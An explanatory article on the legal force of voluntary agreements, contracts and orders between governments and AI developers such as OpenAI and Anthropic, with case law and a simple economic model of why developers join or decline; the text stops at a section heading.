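# Voluntary government agreements and the AI developers that decline them

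## What governments can offer, request and order

Governments deal with the companies that build large AI models partly through law and partly through agreement. The agreements range from public safety pledges and pre-release testing to purchasing contracts. Since mid-2026, politicians and company executives have also proposed that the public own part of the companies. An agreement creates duties only for those who enter it. When a developer declines, the government can withhold something the developer wants, use a legal power it already has, or ask the legislature for a new one. The United States has relied heavily on agreements. The European Union has passed a general statute, the AI Act, and offers companies a voluntary code as one way to show compliance.

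In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares and had proposed that other leading American developers do the same. According to CTV News's account of the report, the shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, a state-owned corporation that began with oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree. A month earlier, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) had described OpenAI's rival Anthropic as sitting out a plan to donate shares.

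Under a scheme of donations, a developer that declines faces no direct consequence. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) described the framework under discussion that June as voluntary, so a company could keep its shares without breaking a promise or a law. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 2 June that would also put shares in public hands, but through a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Those firms could not lawfully decline to pay it.

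### The companies and the agencies

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, makes Gemini, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for its Llama models. It let the public download their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Microsoft builds its own models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud. The best-known developer outside the United States is probably DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also publishes its weights.

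The Department of Defense is both a large customer and the source of some of the sharpest disputes. An executive order of September 2025 let it call itself the Department of War, but its name in the 1949 statute is still the Department of Defense, and both names appear in court papers. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, announced its own agreement with Anthropic to supply a government version of Claude to all three branches.

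The Commerce Department administers export controls on advanced chips and other sensitive technology. It also contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government evaluators examine models before public release, and developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see the models' underlying capabilities. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI had made earlier agreements, announced in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft,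 and xAI* reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

### Four instruments and the test of refusal

Governments can use four instruments with AI developers: a voluntary commitment, a contract, a condition on a benefit and a legal order. These differ in what happens if a developer refuses. The name of an arrangement is a poor guide to its force, because officials and companies use words such as "agreement", "framework" and "partnership" loosely.

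A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no contract or statute obliges it to keep. A developer that refuses to make one suffers no legal consequence, but it may attract criticism or face a regulatory threat, which is the prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary cooperation fails. In July 2023 seven American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made safety promises at the White House's invitation. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, according to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. The Associated Press observed in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some of the promises called for outside oversight of AI systems but did not detail who would audit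 the technology or hold the companies to account.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also relies on consent. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order says it must not be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* contrasted this with earlier talk among officials of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the scheme "voluntary in form" but pointed to the lasting systems it sets up, including classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. The scheme is still voluntary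 under the refusal test, however a later government might use those systems.

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. In common-law systems such as those of the United States and Britain, it usually requires consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. If a developer turns down a contract, the government has no claim against it. A developer that signs and then fails to perform is in breach, and the government can seek compensation or another remedy. Each party owes duties to the other but, under the rule of privity, not to anyone else. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers shows how much a company may have to rely on the contract alone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used its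 model.

A government can attach a condition to a benefit, so that whoever refuses the condition goes without the benefit. When the benefit is a government purchase, this is called a procurement condition. For example, a 1936 statute required companies selling goods to the federal government to pay their workers at least a minimum wage set by the Secretary of Labor, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). A manufacturer that disliked the wage could sell to someone else. The benefit can also be a permission, such as an export licence, which allows a company to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. AMD and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.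 A chipmaker that refused would have lost those sales, because exporting controlled chips without a licence is illegal.

American courts let the government attach terms to most benefits, but not terms that reach too far into constitutional rights. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned federal money for groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad. One term barred the groups from spending the money on promoting prostitution. Another, which the groups challenged, required almost every recipient to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court said that a party that objects to a funding condition can ordinarily decline the funds. But it struck down the second term by six votes to two, because the term governed what the groups said outside the funded programme, with their own money and time. Lawyers call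 such a term an unconstitutional condition, meaning that it offers a benefit only if the recipient gives up a constitutional right, in circumstances where the courts forbid the exchange. The majority admitted that the line between defining a programme and controlling speech outside it is "hardly clear".

A developer that refuses a legal order faces penalties or enforcement by a court. It can challenge the order but cannot simply decline it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models, including one called Fable 5, because of a government order to keep the technology away from foreign nationals. Days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after what CTV News described as a request from the administration. The two companies took similar steps for different legal reasons. The difference may have felt smaller to people at OpenAI, since the Axios article *OpenAI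 courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the White House as still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. The request was voluntary only in a limited sense if refusing it would have brought an order the next day.

### Buyer, owner and sovereign

The tools a government can use with a developer depend on whether it is acting as a buyer of AI services, a shareholder, or the authority that makes and enforces the law.

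The government has wide freedom to set the terms on which it buys. The Supreme Court has said that the government, like private individuals and businesses, has an "unrestricted power" to set those terms, in a passage quoted in the law review article *Administrative Discretion in the Award of Federal Contracts*. The reasoning is that the government is spending public money on things it needs, and that nobody has a right to its business. The article found the choice of supplier a harder question than the choice of terms. Contractors also keep some free-speech protection. If officials end or refuse a contract because of what a company has said, courts weigh the company's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations.

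Shares usually give their owner votes and a part of any dividends. In August 2025 the federal government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants into stock, at a price Tom's Hardware reported as $20.47 a share. Owning such a stake does not give the government a general power to command the company, and a 5% stake in a developer would ordinarily leave other shareholders in control. The government also needs legal authority to hold the shares. It acquired the Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing, but Axios expected a deal with AI developers to require a new act of Congress. Axios also pointed out that a government holding OpenAI shares would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models.

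When the government acts as sovereign, it can bind people who haven't agreed to anything, so it must meet stricter legal requirements. It needs a source of authority, and it must respect constitutional rights such as free speech and due process (fair notice and a chance to respond). The leading American case on authority arose in April 1952, when President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The government argued that a stoppage would be a national catastrophe. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The Court found it in neither, and the mills went back to their owners.

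In 1978 President Carter required companies to comply with wage and price standards to receive large federal contracts. The standards remained voluntary for companies that did not want those contracts. Unions sued and won at first. On appeal they argued that the case raised the same issue as the steel seizure, but the U.S. Court of Appeals disagreed and upheld the programme in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). Truman had claimed an inherent power to deal with emergencies, while Carter's lawyers relied on authority over federal purchasing that Congress had delegated to the President.

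In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose its AI supplier, but held that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power" when it barred Anthropic from all federal agencies and told defence contractors to stop doing business with the company. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

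### Ways of not taking part

A non-participant is a developer that declines an arrangement by refusing to sign, signing only part or withdrawing. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, and signatories may use it to show that they meet duties the AI Act imposes on everyone it covers. Meta still has those duties, but it gave up a convenient way to show that it meets them.

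xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Partial signature was possible because the code has separate chapters. In a contract negotiation, by contrast, a company that accepts most of the terms has made a counter-offer, and there is no contract until the other side agrees. Anthropic was in that position with the Defense Department, having dropped most of its restrictions on military use and kept two.

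Breaking a signed agreement differs from declining to sign one, because the developer has already accepted the obligation. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly providing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Because the commitments were voluntary, the parliamentarians' recourse was an open letter. If the same commitments had been terms of a contract, the other party could have gone to court.

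Withdrawal means that a developer leaves an arrangement it had joined. In 2018, for example, Google decided after employee protests not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A developer that leaves when its agreement expires, as Google did, breaks no promise, but leaving earlier may be a breach, depending on what it signed.

Some developers are beyond a government's reach, whether or not anyone has asked them to sign an agreement. Because DeepSeek trains its models in China, American officials have no practical way to make it submit one for testing before release, though they can keep its products off government devices or restrict its business in the United States. A model is even harder to control once its weights are published. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it let anyone download, modify and redistribute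 the weights, and it could not recall those copies even if it later promised to or was ordered to. The same is true of weights published by an American company such as Meta, even though the company is subject to American law.

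## When a promise to a government is legally enforceable

Suppose two developers each promise the government that officials can test their next model before release. If one makes the promise in a press release and the other in a signed contract that pays for the testing, the government can ordinarily sue only the second for breaking it. The difference comes from the rules on how a contract forms, which are stricter when the United States is a party.

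### The elements of a contract with the United States

In *Goodnow v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit listed what someone suing the United States for breach of contract must show. Both sides must have intended to make a contract, and each must have given consideration. One side must have made an unambiguous offer that the other accepted. The official who made the deal must have had actual authority to bind the government, and the terms must be definite enough for a court to apply. Lloyd Goodnow, who lost the case, alleged that a former congressman had hired his company to gather information on terrorist training camps. He had not alleged that the congressman had authority to bind the government, and his complaint gave no details of the services or the price.

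Agreements with AI developers are often unenforceable because the parties state in writing that they do not intend to be legally bound. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), signed in December by a British cabinet minister and the company's chief executive, resembles a contract in that it names the parties and runs for 36 months, but its general terms make it "voluntary, not legally binding". The same words appear in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. Much of the DeepMind memorandum would also be too vague to enforce. The company "may offer" engineering help and "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and a court could not easily decide whether it had tried hard enough.

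An acceptance has to match the offer. A reply with different terms can be a counter-offer, which the other side can accept, sometimes by going ahead with the deal. In *First Commerce Corporation v. United States*, a bank had asked regulators for favourable accounting treatment in exchange for taking over a failing savings bank. The regulators granted different terms, and the trial court found no contract. Judge Clevenger agreed that the terms did not match but held that the trial court should also have considered whether the bank had accepted a counter-offer.

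Negotiations over military AI have left similar doubts. On 4 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, emailed the company's chief executive that "we are very close here", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Being close to an agreement does not amount to accepting one. A day earlier, Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the department had agreed on changes to their contract but had not signed the new language. Relying on an unsigned understanding with the government is risky. In its Supreme Court brief in *Harbert/Lummus Agrifuels Projects v. United States*, the Department of Justice defended a 1998 appeal ruling that had overturned a company's victory in a dispute over an alleged oral contract.

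Consideration is easy to find in a purchase, where the government pays and the developer supplies a model. A testing arrangement may contain it too, since the developer provides access and receives the evaluators' findings. Courts don't generally ask whether a bargain was fair. Consideration is harder to find in a public pledge, because the government seems to promise nothing in return. The government arguably offered to hold off on regulation, but executive branch officials cannot promise that Congress won't regulate, and a court would want evidence that they had actually bargained for the pledge on those terms.

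The requirement that a government agent have actual authority produces the harshest results. In 1945 Idaho wheat growers applied for insurance from a federal corporation and told its local agent that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres. The agent said the whole crop was insurable. After drought destroyed most of it, the corporation refused to pay for the reseeded land because a published regulation excluded reseeded wheat. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the corporation in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Justice Frankfurter's majority opinion assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority, even if the agent doesn't know the limits himself. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought it absurd to expect farmers to follow the Federal Register, where agencies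 publish their rules, because reading it all would leave them no time to plant crops.

A developer can more easily hire lawyers than a wheat grower can, but it too can enforce a promise only if the official who made it had actual authority to bind the government. That person is usually a contracting officer, not the senior official who announces the deal. In March 2026 Sam Altman posted amendments to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement on X. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That assurance is far more likely to be enforceable if an authorised officer signed a contract that includes it. The rule favours the government, since a private company can be bound by an executive who only appeared to have authority.

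### The legal forms

Most federal purchases of AI are ordinary procurement contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that agencies usually buy AI as a commercial product. The starting point is the seller's standard terms, including its usage policy, and the government may have to give something extra for wider rights. When an agency adds an AI feature to an existing software licence, the terms of that licence generally apply. Agencies can negotiate a tailored contract through a different procedure, but they often avoid that procedure for AI because it is slow.

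The Defense Department has often preferred what the law calls "other transactions", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes as legally binding contracts that are exempt from many procurement laws. The department can use them for research, prototypes and the production of successful prototypes. It recorded 4,391 actions under such agreements in fiscal year 2022, up from 496 five years earlier. In 2025 it used them for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Outsiders have had trouble finding out what the companies promised. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) relied on records that the news site had sued to obtain.

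Fewer standard rules apply to an other transaction, so the parties have to write more of the rules themselves. However, the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for defence purchasers, warns that these are not "anything goes" instruments and that the laws on federal spending still apply. Courts will hear claims for breach. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described a case in which the Court of Federal Claims handled such a claim much as it would any contract dispute, and the contractor, Spectre Corp., lost. Spectre appealed, but the parties agreed to end the case in December 2025, so the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Spectre Corp. v. United States* (2025) contains no ruling on the dispute.

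A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory work with a company on a shared project. Both can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the company can contribute money. NIST used these agreements to enrol members in its AI safety consortium. The agreements can create binding duties, for example about who owns an invention, but a general promise to collaborate gives a court little to enforce.

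Non-binding memoranda record what each side intends to do. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. When NIST announced the testing deals of May 2026, it called them "agreements" and did not specify their legal form. A court would look at whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the other elements of a contract were present, rather than at whether the document was called an "agreement" or a "memorandum".

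### Why one developer's deal does not bind another

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only its parties, so OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon could not oblige Anthropic to drop its restrictions. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI wrote that it hoped more labs would consider the same deal, but each lab would have to accept it separately. Likewise, if five developers sign a binding agreement to give the public some of their shares, a sixth that does not sign owes none.

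Two parties to a contract can agree to benefit a third party and let it sue if one of them fails to deliver. But American courts are wary of finding such rights in government contracts, since almost all of them are meant to benefit the public in some way. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), county-run health facilities tried to sue drug companies for charging more than their pricing agreements with the federal government allowed. The Supreme Court did not allow the suit, partly because the agreements simply recorded duties that Congress had created and had left to the government to enforce. An American who feared surveillance would probably face the same obstacle in trying to enforce OpenAI's contract, but could still bring constitutional claims against the government.

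A prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government, may also have to put certain clauses into its contracts with subcontractors. A subcontractor takes on those duties by signing its own contract, and ordinarily owes them to the prime contractor. Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks partly through a platform run by Palantir, a data-analysis company. As Tillipman pointed out, the terms between Palantir and Anthropic may therefore matter more than any direct agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the Pentagon broke a restriction that only Palantir had accepted, Anthropic might have a claim against Palantir but not against the government.

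A company doesn't become a subcontractor just because a contractor uses its software. The supply chain risk designation was a formal finding that let the department exclude Anthropic from sensitive systems. In the litigation over it, Justice Department lawyers conceded that a defence contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (Wiley Rein, 2026) lists this among several concessions. Government contractors can therefore use a developer's products even if the developer refuses to deal with the government and has agreed to none of its terms.

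### What each side can recover

A developer that sues the United States for breach normally seeks money in the Court of Federal Claims. The court has no general power to issue injunctions, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) noted. Under an ordinary procurement contract, the developer must first submit its claim to the contracting officer, and it generally has a year to challenge the officer's decision in the court. It usually has to keep performing during the dispute. Other transaction agreements fall outside the statute that sets up this process, so a developer with a badly drafted agreement may have no agreed procedure for disputes.

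Specific performance, an order to carry out the contract itself, is rarer still. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, described a security company that asked a contract appeals board to reinstate its cancelled contract with the General Services Administration. The board said it had no power to do so. The government had terminated the contract for convenience, which requires no fault on the contractor's part. A company in that position can typically recover the cost of work already done and a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit it expected from the rest, so a contract with a $200 million ceiling does not guarantee $200 million in revenue. The company can challenge a termination made in bad faith, but bad faith is hard to prove.

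If the developer breaches the contract, the government can end it for default and claim damages, which may include the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can also ask a court to order performance, but judges are reluctant to supervise skilled work over a long period. In a war, the government might act without a court order. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, military commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available. A contractual right to leave may therefore be of little use to a developer when it most wants to leave.

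The government can also change the law while a contract is in force. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it is not liable as a contractor for public and general measures it takes as a sovereign. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the army lost money because the federal agency then running the railways stopped shipping silk by freight. The Supreme Court denied him damages. The government had not imposed the embargo to escape his contract, and a private seller would not have been liable for it either.

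*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limited that defence. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by agreeing that they could count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards their required capital. In 1989 Congress largely ended the practice, and some of the institutions suddenly fell short of their capital requirements. Seven justices held the government liable for breach, though they did not all agree on the reasoning. In the lead opinion, Justice Souter read the agreements as a promise that the government would bear the cost to these institutions if Congress changed the rules, which it remained free to do.

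Under *Winstar*, an AI developer might obtain an enforceable promise of compensation if later regulation took away the benefit of its agreement. The promise would need clear terms and an official with authority to make it, and even then it could not stop the regulation. A developer that had stayed out would have to obey the new law and could not claim compensation under another company's contract. An order aimed at one company is different because it is hard to call public and general. When Anthropic won in August 2026, the court relied on the Constitution and on statutes governing the agencies, not on this point.

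### A developer's restrictions once the government is the user

Under usage policies, the government or its contractor makes a promise to the developer, rather than the reverse. The California court called Anthropic's military policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring system recorded risk scores for the department's prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the system could not block anything. The company also could not send a corrective update. It would have had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before allowing its use.

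These facts helped Anthropic in court, where the government had suggested that the company might sabotage its own model during a military operation. They also mean that Anthropic might never learn that a user had broken its policy. If it did learn, it could complain, sue for money or refuse to supply the next model, but the surveillance or strike would already have happened.

Some restrictions are part of the model itself, because it is trained to decline certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Buyers can also bargain over these restrictions. The Intercept (2026) obtained files in which the Defense Department asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates".

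OpenAI argued that its own limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's because its models would run only in the cloud, with its safety systems in place and its security-cleared staff involved. If this description is accurate, it is an advantage, because software can block a request immediately, while a lawsuit takes time. The published terms don't specify what happens if that software blocks a lawful use. The contract allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has claimed "full discretion" over its safety systems, and Washington Technology noted that the language that would settle such a conflict is not public. Altman told staff that he hoped the government would want the best models "even if our safety stack annoys them", so he seems to have been relying more on bargaining power than on a contractual right.

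Critics have also questioned the wording of OpenAI's restrictions. The amended terms rule out intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman worried that the word "intentionally" might leave out information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of some other task. OpenAI also maintained that the contract holds the government to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood at signing. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" refers to the law at the time of performance. The contract does cite a weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. Without the full text, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about "lawful purposes", while the dated directive could support either reading.

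### How a public pledge can acquire legal force

A pledge that fails as a contract can still be a statement to customers or investors, and the law punishes some false statements. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC has for years used Section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required.

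The closest precedent for AI pledges is probably Privacy Shield, a scheme set up in 2016 for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. American companies could choose whether to join, but those that publicly committed to its principles exposed themselves to FTC enforcement if they didn't follow them. Officials had designed Privacy Shield to be enforced this way. The 2023 White House pledges had no comparable mechanism, but the legal theory behind FTC enforcement doesn't depend on one. It also wouldn't be hard to argue that consumers care about AI safety promises. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

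The remedy is fairly weak. For a first violation, the FTC typically obtains an order about future conduct, and the company can face large penalties if it breaks that order. Private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, although many states have consumer laws that let them bring similar claims. A company can also openly withdraw a pledge. It may be criticized for this, but it is no longer telling customers it does something it has stopped doing.

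Securities law protects investors similarly. A company may be liable if it knowingly or recklessly misstates a fact that would matter to a reasonable investor, though investors who sue must also show that the misstatement caused them a loss. This applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. A developer that told investors it tested every model with outside experts, when it had stopped doing so, would face a serious legal risk if skipping those tests later led to a costly accident.

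Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises without consideration. The maker should have expected the other side to rely on the promise, the other side must have done so, and enforcement must be necessary to avoid injustice. A government agency could perhaps use the doctrine if it had built a testing laboratory because a developer promised to send it models. It would have a much weaker case if it claimed only that it had put off regulating, since many other things affect whether an agency writes a rule. Developers have even less chance of using the doctrine against the United States, because the Court of Federal Claims does not hear promissory estoppel claims and, as *Merrill* shows, courts give little weight to reliance on an official who lacked authority.

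Companies facing most of these claims would reply that their pledges are too vague or too aspirational to be false, and courts have often accepted that defense. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left over his own conduct, shareholders claimed that the company's ethics code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. The judges reasoned that such a code states aspirations and does not imply that everyone at the company lives up to them. But after an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, another federal court let shareholders pursue claims over what the company had told them about its safety record.

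The objection therefore holds for some sentences in a pledge but not for others. "We will develop AI responsibly" is nearly impossible to disprove. "Outside experts tested this model before release" is a claim about the past that is either true or false. A promise to publish future test results lies in between. Breaking it does not prove that the company lied when making it, but leaving the promise on its website as a description of current practice could become deceptive. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep pledges vague and gives developers a reason not to sign, since a company cannot make a false claim about its testing if it makes no claims about it.

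### One promise in three documents

Suppose a developer, Company A, says it will give government evaluators access to each new model 30 days before release. It could make this promise in a press release, a testing memorandum modelled on the British ones, or a contract under which an agency pays for access.

| | Press release | Testing memorandum | Paid contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to be bound | Doubtful | Ruled out in the text | Yes |
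| Offer and acceptance | Announcement only | Both sides sign | Both sides sign |
| Consideration | None from the government | Perhaps the evaluators' findings | Payment |
| Definite terms | 30 days, but little else | Often only partly | Models, dates and price |
| Official with authority | None involved | Not necessarily | Contracting officer |
| If A breaks the promise | Criticism, possible deception claim | Cooperation may end, possible deception claim if A advertised it | Damages or termination for default |
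| What Company B owes if it never signed | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The elements of a contract have to be considered together. The memorandum may have two signatures, a real exchange and a firm 30-day period, but it would still not be a contract because the parties wrote into it that it should not be one. Without that sentence, a court might find a contract, provided the official who signed had the authority to make it.

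Company B could change its legal position without signing A's agreement. If B falsely told its customers that it also gave evaluators 30 days, it could face a deception claim. If B became A's subcontractor, it might accept a similar duty in the subcontract. Otherwise, the agency could pay A millions of dollars for early access and still have no right to see B's models. If Congress required every developer to give evaluators 30 days, B would have to comply even if it had never dealt with the agency.

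## Why developers join or refuse voluntary schemes

Company B can legally decline a voluntary agreement, so if it joins, it presumably expects to be better off. Economists studied such decisions long before AI developers faced them, because environmental agencies had been asking factories for voluntary promises. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) traces the practice to Japan in the 1960s and Europe in the 1970s. The United States adopted its first voluntary programme for preventing pollution in 1991.

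### What a developer weighs

Let c be the cost to a developer of joining a scheme and b the benefit of membership. Let p be the chance that refusing brings a sanction or a binding rule, and L the cost of that sanction or rule to the developer. A developer that looks only at expected costs and benefits joins if

c < b + pL

Suppose the promised tests would cost a developer 100, membership brings publicity worth 20, and a sanction for not joining would cost 200. If the developer puts the chance of a sanction at 0.3, joining is worth 20 + 0.3 × 200 = 80, which is less than the tests cost, so it declines. At 0.5, joining is worth 120, so it joins. The costs and benefits are equal at 0.4. The developer's decision can therefore depend on how likely it thinks the government is to impose a sanction, even if the scheme stays the same.

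Vidovic and Khanna found four kinds of motive in earlier research on pollution programmes: marketing to green customers, pressure from regulators, pressure from campaign groups, and features of the firm, such as its size and finances. Marketing belongs in b and regulatory pressure in pL. For an AI developer, b might also include hearing from government evaluators about a flaw before customers find it, and c might include a delayed release. Officials can raise b directly, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in its Performance Track programme by giving members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water permits (Innes and Sam, 2008).

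The condition assumes that joining removes the risk. If a developer expects Congress to pass a law with probability 0.5 whether or not the developer signs a pledge, signing does not reduce the risk, and the developer should compare c with b alone. Strictly, p is how much joining reduces the chance of a sanction.

Each side also has an outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. At p = 0.5, the developer's outside option is to save the 100, give up the 20 and face an expected loss of 100. The developer would therefore accept any promise that costs it less than 120, which limits how much the government can ask for. At p = 0.3 the limit is 80, and with no threat it is 20. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements of this kind, in which the threat of legislation induces polluters to take part. Segerson and Miceli (1998),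 in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, asked whether such agreements were good or bad news for the environment. With the figures used here, the answer depends on the threat, because an official with a weak threat can still get signatures, but only on promises that cost the developer little.

The threat of regulation must be credible, meaning that the government can carry it out and will still want to when the time comes, even though legislating takes years and makes enemies. If the legislature is deadlocked and the developer knows it, p is close to zero whatever a minister says. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) pointed out that earlier papers had treated agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt a real threat of regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made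 a tax impossible, though both kinds of agreement would look much the same at signing.

Action against one company can make a threat to the others credible. The June 2026 order to Anthropic gave OpenAI grounds to raise its estimate of p before it agreed to delay GPT-5.6, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

### Leaving the work to the others

So far the sanction has applied to the developer that refused. A statute usually applies to the whole industry, including the firms that cooperated, so each firm has a reason to leave cooperation to the others.

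This example has four developers with the same figures as before. The government will leave the industry alone if at least three of them join. If fewer do, there is a 0.5 chance that it passes a law costing every developer 200. Joining costs each one 80, which is the 100 for tests minus the 20 gained in publicity.

| Other developers that join | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
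|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 180 | 100 | Refuse |
| Two | 80 | 100 | Join |
| Three | 80 | 0 | Refuse |

Once three developers have joined, the fourth can safely refuse. It avoids regulation without paying anything, so every developer would prefer to be the fourth. The scheme can also fail completely. A developer that joins alone pays 80 without reducing the chance of a law, so nobody wants to go first. If p falls to 0.3, even the third developer does better by refusing, because its expected loss from a law is then only 60.

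Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a similar problem with an industry-wide pollution target and the threat of an emissions tax. They found that a scheme can survive free riding because some firms still have reason to take part. But an AI scheme could survive this way without the developer that most worries the government, since three careful developers could meet an industry-wide target while a reckless fourth carried on.

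Officials could insist that all four developers join, which would make each signature essential but also let any one developer block the scheme. Or they could apply the sanction only to developers that refuse. The fourth developer would then join, because joining would be worth 120 and cost 100, as in the first example. In the United States, however, a measure against one named company is harder to defend in court than a general law, as the government found when it tried to exclude Anthropic, although a general law is easier to free ride on.

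### Evidence from the chemical industry

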